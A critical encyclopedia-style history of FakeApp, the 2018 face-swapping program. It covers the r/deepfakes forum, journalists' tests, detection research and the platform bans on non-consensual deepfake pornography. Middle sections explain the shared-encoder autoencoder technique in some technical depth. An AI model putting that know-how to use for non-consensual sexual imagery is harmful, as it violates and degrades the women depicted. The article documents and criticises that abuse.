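# FakeApp, the 2018 desktop program for making deepfakes

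## The face-swapping code posted on Reddit in late 2017

FakeApp was a free Windows program for putting one person's face on another person's body in a video. An anonymous developer released it on Reddit in January 2018. It let people who could not program make deepfakes, which are videos or images in which a neural network has replaced or altered a person's face. Its users mostly made pornography of celebrities without their consent, and the program is known mainly for this use.

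The method FakeApp's developer used came from another person, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" (u/deepfakes), whose username later became the word for face-swapped videos. According to Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018), the name plays on "deep" machine learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and on fake photos.

Before deepfakes, members of r/CelebFakes, a subreddit (a Reddit forum devoted to a single subject), had for years shared still pictures in which someone had used Photoshop to paste a celebrity's face onto a porn performer, according to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018). Automatic face-swapping had a longer history in computer graphics. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) dates the first partly automated systems to between 2004 and 2008, and at least one early system still needed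 a person to mark the facial landmarks and the hairline by hand, according to *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Towards the end of 2017, u/deepfakes began posting videos to r/CelebFakes with faces generated by a neural network.

### The Motherboard report

Samantha Cole, a reporter at Motherboard, Vice's technology site, found the videos on Reddit. Her article of 11 December 2017, "AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All Fucked", was the first in-depth account of them. u/deepfakes told Cole that he was a programmer with an interest in machine learning, not a researcher, and that he had collected the celebrities' faces from image searches, stock photographs and YouTube. He had built the software on free libraries. Know Your Meme's *Deepfakes* names them as Keras and TensorFlow, two toolkits for building neural networks.

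When Cole asked about the ethics, u/deepfakes answered that people can misuse any technology and that nobody can prevent it. He pointed out that a film studio had already recreated a dead actor's performance by similar means. He thought the main difference was that anyone could now do this, and he did not think it was bad for more ordinary people to take up machine learning. This is a reasonable argument for publishing research tools but a weak defence of the videos, because Cole was asking about his own misuse of the technology, for which he had picked the women and the footage.

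### When r/deepfakes began

Sources disagree about who created the subreddit r/deepfakes and when. Know Your Meme says that u/deepfakes created it on 2 November 2017. Anderson, an engineer at Stanford, gives the same date, and the security company Sophos repeats both the date and the founder from a 2019 report by the firm Deeptrace. Motherboard, however, reported that u/deepfakes was posting to r/CelebFakes when its reporters found him in December, and that fans of his work set up r/deepfakes in the following weeks.

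The best evidence is the posts. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, collected 1,256 archived threads from r/deepfakes. The earliest dates from 14 December 2017, three days after Cole's article, and the last from 7 February 2018, the day Reddit closed the forum. Comments from the final month are missing, and nobody knows how many posts disappeared before they could be archived. Still, it would be odd for the archive to have missed exactly the first six weeks by chance.

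So the evidence favours Motherboard on timing, at least for when people began using the forum. The November date may be the date it was registered. If u/deepfakes registered the subreddit on 2 November and nobody used it until the article appeared, that would fit both accounts.

It is harder to establish who founded the forum. In January 2018, Complex (2018) and the technology site The Register both credited u/deepfakes. The Register's report, which Zeus News carried as *FYI*, also said that the forum had appeared "two months ago", which points to late November and matches neither account. Motherboard had been following u/deepfakes since before the forum attracted many users, which is a reason to favour its version, but not a decisive one.

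u/deepfakes then gave the technique away. Vice's *the toxic online culture of ai assisted porn* says that he shared it in a subreddit, and the volunteers who later maintained a public copy of the code traced it to a thread in r/deepfakes.

### One encoder and two decoders

The Reddit user who posted the code never described the method in a paper. The fullest early description is in *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018), a paper on detecting the videos.

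A neural network is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, here the colour values of a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. Training is the search for good weights. A program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired output, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

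An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. This would be trivial if the network did not narrow in the middle. The first half, the encoder E, compresses an image x into a short list of numbers called the latent code. The second half, the decoder D, rebuilds the image from that code alone. Training brings D(E(x)) as close to x as possible, but the match is never exact because autoencoders inherently lose detail, as Zucconi (2018) points out in *An Introduction to Neural Networks and Autoencoders*.

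An ordinary autoencoder hands back the face it received, which is no use for swapping. u/deepfakes trained two of them together and made them share an encoder. Let A be the performer in an existing video and B the person whose face will replace A's. Training pursues two goals at once:

D_A(E(x_A)) ≈ x_A

D_B(E(x_B)) ≈ x_B

The program alternates between running faces of A through E and D_A, adjusting both, and running faces of B through E and D_B, adjusting those. The encoder therefore trains on both people, while each decoder trains on only one. *Celeb-DF* (2019), a paper on deepfake detection, notes that the two sets of photographs do not have to correspond. There is no need for a picture of B with the same expression as A, because the program learns to reproduce each photograph it is given. This is a large part of why ordinary pictures from the web were enough.

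Once training ends, the swap is a single change of decoder:

D_B(E(x_A))

A frame of A goes into the shared encoder, and B's decoder rebuilds a face from the resulting code. If all has gone well, the code holds what varies from picture to picture (expression, angle, lighting), while the decoder supplies what stays constant across pictures of B, such as the shape of the nose. The output is B's face with A's expression. Afchar and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, and the two formulas don't guarantee that the information is split this way.

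To swap a face in a video, software finds the face in each frame, straightens and crops it, generates the replacement, warps that back into position and smooths the edge. The steps before and after generation often failed. When something passed in front of the face, a frame could come out with a large blurred patch, a doubled facial outline or no swap.

### Why the encoder has to be shared

Two autoencoders trained separately would each reconstruct faces well, but swapping their decoders would not work. Zucconi explains in *Understanding the Technology Behind DeepFakes* that their codes would be incompatible because each network learns its own features. For example, the seventh number in the code might track how open the mouth is in A's network but the direction of the light in B's, so B's decoder would render A's open mouth as a change in lighting.

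Two separate training runs will almost certainly arrange the code differently, because the arrangement does not affect the error. If the encoder E ends by applying some reversible scrambling P to the code, and the decoder D starts by undoing it, the result is D(P⁻¹(P(E(x)))), which equals D(E(x)). The rebuilt image is identical, and so is the error. With a single encoder there is only one arrangement, and both decoders are trained on it.

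Sharing the encoder makes the swap possible but doesn't guarantee it. An encoder with spare capacity could use one family of codes for A's faces and a very different family for B's. Both reconstructions would succeed, but the swap, D_B(E(x_A)), would fail because D_B would receive codes unlike any it saw in training. A short code works against this, because describing both people with the same features takes less space. Resemblance between the subjects also helps. Zucconi used the technique to turn apples into kiwis, but thought it unlikely to turn faces into fruit.

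Distortion also helps. During training, the program bends each photograph slightly at random, and the network learns to reconstruct the undistorted original. If W is the bending, the goal for A becomes D_A(E(W(x_A))) ≈ x_A, and likewise for B. u/deepfakes told Motherboard that a few hundred photographs yield millions of distorted ones, and that the network processes someone else's face as another distorted picture, correcting it towards the face it was trained on. A teaching project on GitHub, *swap face*, which turns Daniel Craig into Pierce Brosnan, gives the same explanation and attributes it to people it says wrote the original implementation. They added that the swap might not work without the distortion. Neither account reports a comparison of the method with and without distortion, but the explanation fits the problem well, because a network trained only on undistorted pictures of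 B has not been trained to correct a face.

### From 12,288 numbers to 1,024

The faces were tiny. Afchar and colleagues give the input as 64 pixels by 64, with three colour values for each pixel:

64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288

The encoder reduces those 12,288 numbers to 1,024, one twelfth as many, and the decoder produces 12,288 again.

*FaceForensics++* (2019), another detection paper, describes the stages of a version based on the community's copy of the code. Four layers shrink the image from 64 pixels across to 4. Another layer mixes all the remaining values, and the shared part of the network then enlarges the result once. Each decoder has three more enlarging layers, which bring the picture back to full size. The *swap face* guide describes the encoder's output as 512 small images of 8 by 8, or 32,768 numbers, which is more than the photograph contained. The two descriptions agree if the guide's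 figure is for the output after the first enlargement. The network would then compute all 32,768 numbers from the 1,024 at its narrowest point, so they could carry no more information than those 1,024.

Compression on this scale loses detail, which makes the output blurry. For example, two training photographs of B might produce almost the same code even though one pixel shows a dark crease (brightness 40) in the first and plain skin (brightness 200) in the second. The decoder has to output one value for both. If training penalises the square of the error, an output of 40 or 200 is right for one photograph and wrong by 160 for the other, for a total penalty of 25,600. An output of 120 is wrong by 80 both times, for a total of 12,800. The lowest penalty therefore comes from a grey that appears in neither photograph. The same averaging happens at every pore, eyelash and wrinkle that the code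 is too small to record, so the face looks soft.

Enlarging the generated face to fit the video further reduced its quality. The smallest videos that Afchar and colleagues gathered from the internet were 480 pixels high. A face 192 pixels tall in a frame that size is three times the height of the network's 64-pixel output, so each generated pixel has to cover nine pixels in the frame.

The softness was consistent enough for software to detect the forged videos. Afchar and colleagues trained small detection networks on faces from 175 forged videos and a similar collection of real ones. When they averaged each network's predictions over a video's frames, the better network classified 98.4% of videos correctly. They also found that parts of one network responded to finely detailed eyes, noses and mouths and pushed the prediction towards "real", while other parts responded to a smooth face against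 a detailed background and pushed it towards "forged".

Afchar and colleagues say that a longer code improves the fine details but makes the generated face start to resemble the person in the original video. In the extreme case, where the code holds all 12,288 numbers in the picture and there is no distortion, the encoder can copy the picture and both decoders can copy it back. Both reconstructions are then perfect, but D_B(E(x_A)) equals x_A, the performer's own unaltered face. At intermediate lengths the failure is partial, and A's jaw or brow passes through the code and appears on what should be B's face. Researchers call this identity leakage.

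Training on distorted faces prevents the network from simply copying its input, because the copy would be distorted too. But if the code is long enough, the encoder can still include details specific to A, such as the width of the jaw. The length of the code was therefore a compromise, since a longer code made the picture sharper but less like the intended person.

### What it took to run the code

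Each trained network worked for only one pair of people. Li and colleagues note that a new face required training again from the start, and Afchar and colleagues say that training for a realistic result took several days on conventional processors.

Using the code also took more computer skill than most people have. For example, *deepfakes_faceswap*, an early community copy on GitHub, had no windows or buttons for its main steps. Its maintainers named it in honour of u/deepfakes, who was not involved. Users had to set up a Python programming environment with the right supporting libraries and work by typing commands. They had to gather the photographs themselves and run separate scripts to extract the faces, train the network and convert the pictures. For decent speed they needed a modern graphics card that could run Nvidia's CUDA software. The early version handled only still images, so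 anyone who wanted a video had to split it into frames with another program and put it back together afterwards.

None of this required understanding encoders or latent codes. The maintainers summed up machine learning for newcomers as "training data + trial and error", and asked ordinary users to be patient while developers made the program easier to use. The hard parts for users were installing the software and handling files, which a packaged program could do for them. On 25 January 2018, The Next Web's *Redditors are still fapping to fake celebrity porn created by AI* reported that FakeApp had removed the technical obstacles that kept most amateurs from using the algorithm.

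## FakeApp and what it took to use it, January to June 2018

On 8 January 2018 a Reddit account called deepfakeapp announced FakeApp as "a desktop tool for creating deepfakes", according to Know Your Meme. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* dates the release to early January, Samantha Cole later wrote in Vice that it was mid-January, and other accounts say late December or late January. The 8 January date has the best support because Know Your Meme cites the announcement post. The later dates may be when reporters noticed the program, since Motherboard's article about it appeared only on 24 January.

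Several reports also credited the wrong person. Mimikama, an Austrian fact-checking site, named u/deepfakes as FakeApp's creator. The Quint, an Indian news site, attributed the program to "Deepfake", which it took to be an image-synthesis technique. But deepfakeapp told The Register, in the interview that Zeus News carried, that he was not u/deepfakes. The Register's reporter thought the two had collaborated somewhat, but The Next Web said they had no connection. FakeApp's developer certainly built on u/deepfakes's work, but that isn't evidence that they worked together, because u/deepfakes had already given the code away.

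### What the program automated

The community's scripts required users to install Python and type commands. FakeApp let them do the same work by clicking buttons in a window. Zucconi's *A Practical Tutorial for FakeApp* divides the process into extraction, training and creation.

During extraction, the program split a video into frames, searched each frame for a face and saved a cropped, straightened copy. It also recorded each face's position in the frame. Straightening keeps the eyes in roughly the same place in every picture, so the network doesn't have to use part of its short latent code to encode where they are. Zucconi warns that face detection failed fairly often, so users had to check the results by hand.

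In the training stage, FakeApp ran the shared-encoder method on the two collections of faces for hours. Meanwhile, a preview showed how well the network was rebuilding each face, and a score measured the error. In the creation stage, FakeApp merged the new face into every frame of the target video and joined the frames into a finished video.

Training produced a decoder for each person, so the same network could put B's face on A, with D_B(E(x_A)), or A's face on B, with D_A(E(x_B)). The user could wait until after training to choose the direction.

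*Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021) calls FakeApp's method unknown and mentions a rumour that it followed FaceSwap, an open-source program with one encoder and two decoders. The files FakeApp saved make the rumour very likely true. Zucconi lists them as one encoder and two decoders, marked A and B, whereas two independent autoencoders would have needed two encoders. Afchar and colleagues also describe FakeApp as a user-friendly application that a small community developed from the original script. The list of files does not settle finer details, such as how the program measured error during training, so it is still fair to call those unknown.

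According to FakeApp's documentation, users could complete the whole process without installing Python or reading code. They still needed an Nvidia graphics card, as users of the scripts did, and three or four gigabytes of disk space, according to The Register. They also needed hundreds or thousands of pictures of the person whose face they wanted to use, and several hours for training.

### Trials by journalists

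The Next Web claimed that anyone who could install FakeApp and feed it pictures could now use the technology. Several journalists tested this in the first half of 2018, and most got poor results.

Adi Robertson of The Verge spent a few days using the program in February and wrote in *I'm using AI to face-swap Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos* that "easier isn't the same as foolproof". The steps were not complicated. The Musk and Bezos swap was the best of the attempts, after a few hours of training. A swap of Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber, into a scene from the film *Wall Street* trained overnight but came out somewhat worse.

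The two swaps show that leaving the computer running was not enough, though they used different people and footage and so do not show that longer training hurts. Robertson could not tell how closely the lighting and skin tone had to match. It was also unclear when to stop training, because the error score kept falling without reaching a definite end point. When a video came out badly, the cause could have been the pictures or a mistake by the user. Each attempt took hours, so a beginner could learn from only a few mistakes a day.

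Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, tried AI video tools on himself for *Here Come the Fake Videos, Too* (2018). He found that swapping faces with them was fairly easy and that the result showed little sign of editing, a more favourable verdict than Robertson's.

Poynter, an American journalism institute, tried to make a deepfake in June 2018 and got nothing usable. A year later, Poynter (2019) wrote that "we failed miserably" and that deepfakes were still hard to make, since just extracting the photographs required several days and a lot of server space. That estimate looks high, because Robertson completed at least two swaps in a few days, but it is a fair record of one newsroom's experience.

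The Next Web was right that people who could not program could now run the algorithm. But making a convincing video still depended on choosing suitable footage and recognising a bad training run, which FakeApp did not do for its users. The videos that spread online made the program look better than it was, because people had little reason to post their failures.

### The Obama video and its "56 hours"

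A professional made the best-known FakeApp video. In the clip, which BuzzFeed released on 17 April 2018, Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, and then the filmmaker Jordan Peele is shown speaking the words. Peele and his brother-in-law Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, intended the video as a warning about fake video.

BuzzFeed News described how the video producer Jared Sosa made the fake Obama video. He first pasted Peele's mouth over Obama's, then replaced Obama's jawline with one that moved with Peele's mouth. He used Adobe After Effects, a standard video effects program, and finished with FakeApp to smooth and refine the composite. Peele, who had often impersonated Obama on television, supplied the voice.

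BuzzFeed News reported that this last step took more than 56 hours of automatic processing. A companion piece, *How To Spot A Deepfake Like The Barack Obama–Jordan Peele Video*, gives roughly the same figure and adds that the composite looked clumsy at first but improved the longer FakeApp ran, and that a video effects professional oversaw the work. Tom's Guide's *What's a Deepfake?* repeats this account. However, a Bloomberg explainer, Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018), states that the video required "56 hours of sample recordings".

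The Bloomberg version is almost certainly a mistake. BuzzFeed made the video, and both of its articles describe 56 hours of processing. At 30 frames a second, 56 hours of footage would contain about six million frames (56 × 3,600 × 30 = 6,048,000), far more than the hundreds or thousands of pictures that The Register said were needed. The explainer compares the figure with the 10 to 20 hours of speech that Apple recorded for Siri, so its writer may have mistaken computing time for recording time.

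The Quint mentions a 12-hour run, followed by work on synchronisation. This could be one stage of the 56 hours, but neither BuzzFeed article breaks down the total.

The video is weak evidence that anyone could make a convincing political fake in 2018. Sosa did much of the work by hand in other software, and he said the technique still needed "a good deal of human intervention". He expected the technique to get much better.

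### The developer's account

FakeApp's developer answered reporters' questions under his Reddit username, deepfakeapp. Stylist's *We should all celebrate the deletion of 'Deepfake' celebrity porn videos* gives a reported figure of more than 100,000 FakeApp downloads since January.

A download count is also a poor guide to the number of people making videos, because it can include repeat downloads by people getting new versions and downloads by people who gave up after an error. The program's subreddit, r/fakeapp, gained about 2,500 subscribers in January, according to Know Your Meme.

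The developer wanted to make the program much simpler. In a statement to Motherboard that The Next Web quoted, he described a future version in which a user would pick a video, download a network for a particular face from a public library and swap the faces by pressing one button. Each network worked for only one pair of people, so a network downloaded for one face would have been unreliable on a video of anyone outside that pair. The library would have needed an encoder trained on many faces, or a separate network for every pair.

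When The Register asked why he had made a program so open to misuse, he said he wanted to bring face-swapping to people without a technical background. He conceded that "some will abuse it" and thought nobody could prevent that, but he was optimistic that the community would mostly keep making creative and positive work, as he said it had so far. He cited a user's recreation of the young Princess Leia from the film *Rogue One*, which he found almost identical to the studio's version.

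FakeApp's developer released the program in r/deepfakes, a forum devoted to fake pornography. The Register reported that he distributed it there with instructions while members were posting fake pornography of actresses and singers. He must have known what most of his first users wanted it for.

His defence has some merit, since the code was already public, people did use it for harmless film parodies, and somebody else would probably have packaged it before long. But these points defend only the existence of the technology, not his decision to offer the program first to people who were already making sexual videos of women without their consent. His praise for the community's work "so far" is even harder to defend, since by then the forum's main product was pornography.

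### Detecting the videos

In the same year, Afchar and colleagues built MesoNet, which was, as far as they knew, the first detector designed for these videos. No collection of deepfakes existed to train on, and making one would have been slow, so they downloaded 175 forged videos from the internet. Their networks were small, with fewer than 29,000 adjustable weights, and trained in a few hours on an ordinary computer.

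The two versions of MesoNet classified about 89% and 92% of single frames correctly, and averaging over each video raised the better version's accuracy to 98.4%. Averaging works well when only a few frames are misleading, such as when a hand briefly passes in front of the face. Afchar and colleagues point out that theory does not guarantee the gain, because neighbouring frames are similar and the detector can make the same mistake on all of them.

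MesoNet did much worse on videos from other sources. In research published in 2021, Pu and colleagues gathered 1,869 deepfakes from YouTube and the Chinese video site Bilibili and ran seven detectors on them, alongside a similar number of real videos. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged videos that really are fake) with recall (the share of fakes that the detector flags):

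F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The simpler version of MesoNet had a precision of 64% and a recall of 87%, for an F1 of 74%. This F1 is modest, because a detector that labels every video fake would get 67% on equal numbers of real and fake videos, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

Its score was worse on a research collection of 49 videos made with FakeApp itself, where it flagged only 35% of the fakes. Most of the videos it flagged were real, and its F1 was 37%. The collection is too small for the exact figure to mean much, but FakeApp's videos were not inherently hard to detect, since Xception, a larger network trained on a different collection of forgeries, scored 94% on them.

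A detector called DSP-FWA scored 86% without training on any deepfakes. Its developers had trained it on real faces that they shrank, blurred and warped back into place to imitate the marks that face-swapping leaves. Xception detected none of the fakes in another research collection. Pu and colleagues attributed such failures to differences between the videos a detector was trained on and those it later analyzed.

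None of the seven detectors scored above 77% on the full set of internet videos. The winning entry in a detection competition run by Facebook reached 81%, but 29% of the videos it flagged were real. Pu and colleagues concluded that the detectors were not ready for practical use.

### After version 2.2

In February 2018 deepfakeapp damaged his program's reputation by releasing version 2.2 with an optional cryptocurrency miner, software that uses a computer's processing power to earn digital currency. He withdrew the release after a day and uploaded it again without the miner. Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes FakeApp tool (briefly) includes cryptominer* (2018) reported the miner and noted that FakeApp already pushed a computer's processors hard and that mining would have added to the load. The same month, Reddit closed r/fakeapp, where users had mostly discussed technical problems.

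Version 2.2 appears to have been FakeApp's last. Open-source programs then overtook it, including FaceSwap and DeepFaceLab. DeepFaceLab's developers split it off from FaceSwap in 2018. It offered several network designs, the largest of which produced faces 512 pixels wide, compared with 64 pixels in the original method.

Pu and colleagues found only a slight rise in YouTube deepfakes when FakeApp came out in January 2018. The largest jump came at the start of 2019, as the open-source programs became popular. Of the 241 YouTube videos whose makers named their software, 94.2% used DeepFaceLab, leaving about 14 for FakeApp and FaceSwap combined. These figures understate FakeApp's early role because Pu and colleagues excluded pornography, the program's main use, and collected their videos in February and March 2020, two years after its peak. FakeApp had shut down by the time they published in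 2021, but the date and reason are not known.

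## Fake pornography and the bans of early 2018

On 25 January 2018, the day after Motherboard's article about FakeApp, r/deepfakes had about 15,000 members, according to The Next Web. The Register, as carried by Zeus News, reported more than 17,000 that week, and IBTimes UK reported almost 30,000, probably a few days later. By 6 February, the day before Reddit closed the forum, it had 90,000 members, according to Vice's *Twitter Is the Latest Platform to Ban AI-Generated Porn*. Counts from the last two days range from just under 90,000 to the 91,000 in the BBC's *Deepfake pornographic videos banned by Twitter*. By any of these final counts, membership grew about sixfold in 13 days, doubling roughly every five days.

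Subscribing to a subreddit takes one click, so these figures are a poor measure of how many members made videos. The growth also coincided with the press coverage, and many of the new members probably found the forum through articles condemning it.

### The people in the videos

Most of the faces belonged to female actors, pop singers and television personalities. These women were easy targets because their interviews and publicity photographs supplied the hundreds of pictures needed for training. The range soon widened. By late January The Next Web had seen a video with the face of a member of Catalonia's parliament, and forum members mentioned Japanese performers hardly known in the West. In mid-February *Desi Deepfakes are already a thing* (Sharma, 2018) described a Pornhub account, apparently run from New Delhi, with five videos of three Bollywood actresses. The BBC reported that some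 users had begun using the faces of YouTube personalities, and that others were said to have made illegal child abuse imagery from photographs of under-16s.

Users also made videos of women they knew. They took photographs from the women's social media accounts, according to Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* (2018), which summarised Motherboard's reporting. Vice mentions high school girlfriends among the targets, and Gizmodo's *The Purge of AI-Assisted Fake Porn Has Begun* mentions classmates and former partners.

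The forum's rules discouraged members from using the faces of minors and non-celebrities, according to The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018). The moderators evidently saw that a fake video could hurt a private person, but they did not explain why a famous woman's consent mattered less. The rule also could not stop a member from making a video and sharing it elsewhere.

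A year later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that people were ordering videos of coworkers, classmates and friends for about $20 each. Anita Sarkeesian, a media critic whose face deepfake makers had used, told the paper that such videos could damage the job prospects, relationships and mental health of women with no public profile. She called the videos a weapon for silencing and degrading women.

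Each video also used the body of a second woman, a performer who had agreed to make the original film but not to have someone else's face put on her body. Early reports named several of these performers alongside the celebrities but quoted none of them. According to Naked Security's *Deepfake porn videos banned by Reddit, Twitter, Pornhub*, Charles Duan, a technology policy specialist at the R Street Institute think tank, thought the maker of the original video had the strongest copyright claim. The maker is often a studio, in which case neither woman holds the claim.

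Performers who own their material have also had trouble getting altered copies removed. Fortune (2024) described a creator in Miami who repeatedly told Instagram that another account was selling her content with a different face swapped in. The account stayed up for many months, until Fortune began investigating.

### The users' defence

In late January a member called Gravity_Horse posted a long defence of the forum. The post opened by conceding that the work "isn't wholesome or honorable" and was "derogatory, vulgar, and blindsiding" to the women. Sophos News' *AI fake porn could cast any of us* (2018) quotes and disputes the defence. IBTimes UK names the writer as "self.deepfakes", but that is the label Reddit put on text posts in the forum.

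Gravity_Horse then argued that members had no malicious intent and were experimenting with a technology that would have arrived anyway. Gravity_Horse considered it safer with the general public, who could get everyone used to it, than with a few people who would use it for blackmail, and added that Photoshop had existed for years without flooding the courts with forged evidence. Gravity_Horse also claimed that revenge porn would lose its power once anyone could fake a sex video, because victims of real leaks could dismiss them as fakes.

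The last argument may hold for some victims of real leaks, but it assumes that a video does harm only when people believe it. Members of r/deepfakes knew their videos were fake and watched them anyway, and the women objected to the use of their faces whether or not anyone was fooled. The blackmail argument fails because, as Sophos News pointed out, a free public program is also available to blackmailers.

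### Discord and Gfycat

The chat service Discord was the first to act. On Friday 26 January it closed a user-created group called "deepfakes", which had separate channels for general discussion, training pictures and finished videos. About 150 people were logged in that day, according to Business Insider's *Discord just shut down a chat group dedicated to sharing porn videos*. Discord applied its existing rule against non-consensual pornography, which called for closing the group and permanently banning its users. It did so only after Business Insider asked about the group, which Discord had not found on its own.

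The group's rules also required members to be polite to one another and banned pictures of "amateurs" and children. Sophos News' *Deepfakes AI celebrity porn channel shut down by Discord* objected that these rules treated famous women as "lesser humans" whose images anyone could use.

Gfycat hosted short looping clips, including many that r/deepfakes members linked to. The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018) reported that on 31 January members noticed that most clips more than a day old had vanished. One member doubted that copyright complaints were the cause, because even clips with obscure faces or botched swaps were gone. Gfycat confirmed that it was deleting the videos on its own initiative. It had no rule specifically about non-consensual sexual imagery and relied on a clause that let it remove anything "objectionable". Some harmless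 clips of Nicolas Cage seem to have disappeared as well.

Hathaway's *The desperate race to stop fake celebrity porn* describes the automatic checks that Gfycat added in February. Gfycat adapted two programs it already had. Angora searched the web for better copies of a clip, and Maru recognised well-known faces. Together they could expose a swap if, for example, Maru recognised an actress in a clip and Angora matched the clip to a film with someone else in it. A human reviewer made the final decision, which Gfycat used to train the software further. The approach suited celebrities, because there were plenty of reference pictures of them, but was much less useful for a classmate's face.

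FakeApp's developer told Hathaway that he would never try to help users evade such software, because passing off the videos as real was "profoundly unethical". This objection to deception did not cover videos that were labelled as fake but made without the woman's consent.

About half a year after the January purge, Vice's *Gfycat's AI Solution for Fighting Deepfakes Isn't Working* found several of the earliest and best-known videos still online at their original addresses. Gfycat replied that it had more than 40 million older uploads, that scanning them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that it relied on users to report what it had missed. The purge may have missed these videos because it followed links from r/deepfakes, but u/deepfakes had posted his first work in r/CelebFakes.

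The age of the uploads does not explain everything, however. The software was supposed to catch new uploads, but when Vice's reporter uploaded a fresh copy of one of the videos, it was still online several hours later.

### Pornhub and Twitter

On 6 February Pornhub said that deepfakes broke its existing terms of service, which prohibited content published without a person's consent. It promised to remove such videos "as soon as we are made aware of it", which meant waiting for reports. Later that month Pornhub told Hathaway that it used keyword blocking, user flags and human moderators, but no AI. This seemed to Hathaway to have been enough to discourage uploaders.

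Pornhub had promised to ban deepfakes, but they remained on the site. Sharma found the Bollywood videos there on 14 February, openly labelled as deepfakes. The Next Web's *Pornhub promised to ban 'deepfakes' videos. And it failed miserably* (2018) reported that in April Charlie Warzel of BuzzFeed typed "deepfake" into the search box on Pornhub's home page and found more than 70 videos. Pornhub had blocked the search term "deepfakes" but not "deepfake" or "deep fakes". The count is a minimum, since the search could only find videos whose uploaders had used the word.

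Twitter announced its ban on the same day as Pornhub. Twitter allowed pornography, but its intimate media policy prohibited sexual pictures and videos "produced or distributed without their consent". It said it would suspend the original posters of such material and any account devoted to it. Vice's reporter had asked about one such account earlier that day, and Twitter suspended it within hours. None of the reports describes Twitter searching for other such accounts.

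### Reddit rewrites its rule

When Twitter announced its ban, Reddit had gone 12 days without answering Motherboard's questions. Some members thought the forum was safe because Reddit hosted almost none of the videos, only links to them.

From March 2015, the year after users spread stolen nude photographs of celebrities on Reddit, anyone could ask the site to remove links to nude or sexual images of themselves posted without their permission, according to Swinburne University's *Reddit tackles 'revenge porn' and celebrity nudes* (2015). By early 2018 the rule covered images of any person "taken or posted without their permission", as quoted by Gizmodo. Gizmodo thought deepfakes probably broke the rule, but a member could object that nobody had taken a nude picture of the celebrity, since the naked body belonged to a performer who had agreed to be filmed.

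The new text of 7 February closed this gap by prohibiting sexual images of any person "apparently created or posted without their permission, including depictions that have been faked". It also prohibited posting pictures of someone in order to fake explicit content or to ask for "lookalike" pornography, as PC Gamer's *Reddit bans 'Deepfakes' subreddit, the home of the fake Witcher porn* reported. This second clause extended the ban to preparing the videos, because makers needed collections of the target's photographs and looked for performers who resembled her.

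Reddit had covered involuntary pornography and sexual content involving minors in a single rule until that day, when it split the rule in two. The division makes sense because permission can make a sexual image acceptable only when the person shown is an adult. *Reddit's New Pornography Rules Includes Ban of 'Fantasy' Minor Content* (Loveridge, 2018) reports that the rule on minors also covered fantasy content.

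Reddit closed r/deepfakes at about 1 p.m. Eastern time. Vice reported that it also closed r/CelebFakes and r/YouTubeFakes, a similar forum for doctored photographs of YouTubers. Users of these older forums had made by hand the kind of fakes the new rule described, and Reddit had tolerated the forums until a neural network made the practice famous. One user quoted by DW concluded that Reddit was responding to the attention rather than to its own morals, and the timing supports that view.

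r/FakeApp stayed open at first because members posted no pornography there. A week later it still linked to the latest version of the program, according to Sharma. Reddit was enforcing a rule about images, and a forum about software did not break it, even though the software's main use was to make the images Reddit had just banned.

Reddit said that in future cases it would rely on "first-party reports", meaning complaints from the people depicted, and would take context into account, according to The Week's *Deepfakes: Reddit bans AI-generated fake celebrity porn*. This leaves victims to discover and report the videos themselves. A celebrity may hear about a video from the press, but a student may never learn that a classmate has made one.

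### From r/deepfakes to MrDeepFakes

Users had begun to leave before Reddit acted. After Gfycat's purge, some recommended Russian social networks. Sharma found two websites registered on 31 January, the day members noticed the purge. Sharma also found a new forum that had more than 7,000 members by 14 February. That was less than a tenth of the audience r/deepfakes had a week earlier, so the closure scattered the community for a time.

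The most successful replacement for r/deepfakes was MrDeepFakes, a website dedicated to fake pornography that opened in 2018. By November 2023 it had about 12 million monthly users, compared with the subreddit's 90,000 subscribers. The two measures differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Unlike MrDeepFakes, r/deepfakes had depended on Reddit, a company with advertisers and a reputation to protect.

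Members of the site could also pay one another for custom videos, mostly of public figures. DeepFaceLab, the open-source program that overtook FakeApp, linked to the site from its GitHub page for technical support, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). The site therefore helped people make deepfakes as well as share them, as r/deepfakes had.

MrDeepFakes closed on 4 May 2025 because, according to a notice, an unnamed "critical service provider" had ended its service. Three days later, CBC News, Bellingcat and two Danish outlets published an investigation linking a Canadian pharmacist to the site. The reporters' enquiries may also have contributed to the closure.

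Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale examined 400 web addresses in February and March 2026 and found 88 sites hosting AI-generated non-consensual sexual imagery, 38 of them devoted to it, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) reported that five companies dominated the supply of services such as hosting, security certificates and email. The researchers found the sites through keyword searches and Google alerts, so the study covers the visible part of the trade and does not measure how much people make and share in private.

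### Measuring the trade

The best-known early figure is from 2019, when the security firm Deeptrace, later renamed Sensity, found that 96% of deepfake videos were sexual and made without consent, according to the personal website Axbom. The figure shows how people were using the technology a year and a half after the bans. Nobody had made a comparable count before the bans, so it does not show whether they reduced the number of videos.

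In September 2026, *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) reported on a search for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union. The search linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography, or about one in fourteen of the women and one in five hundred of the men.

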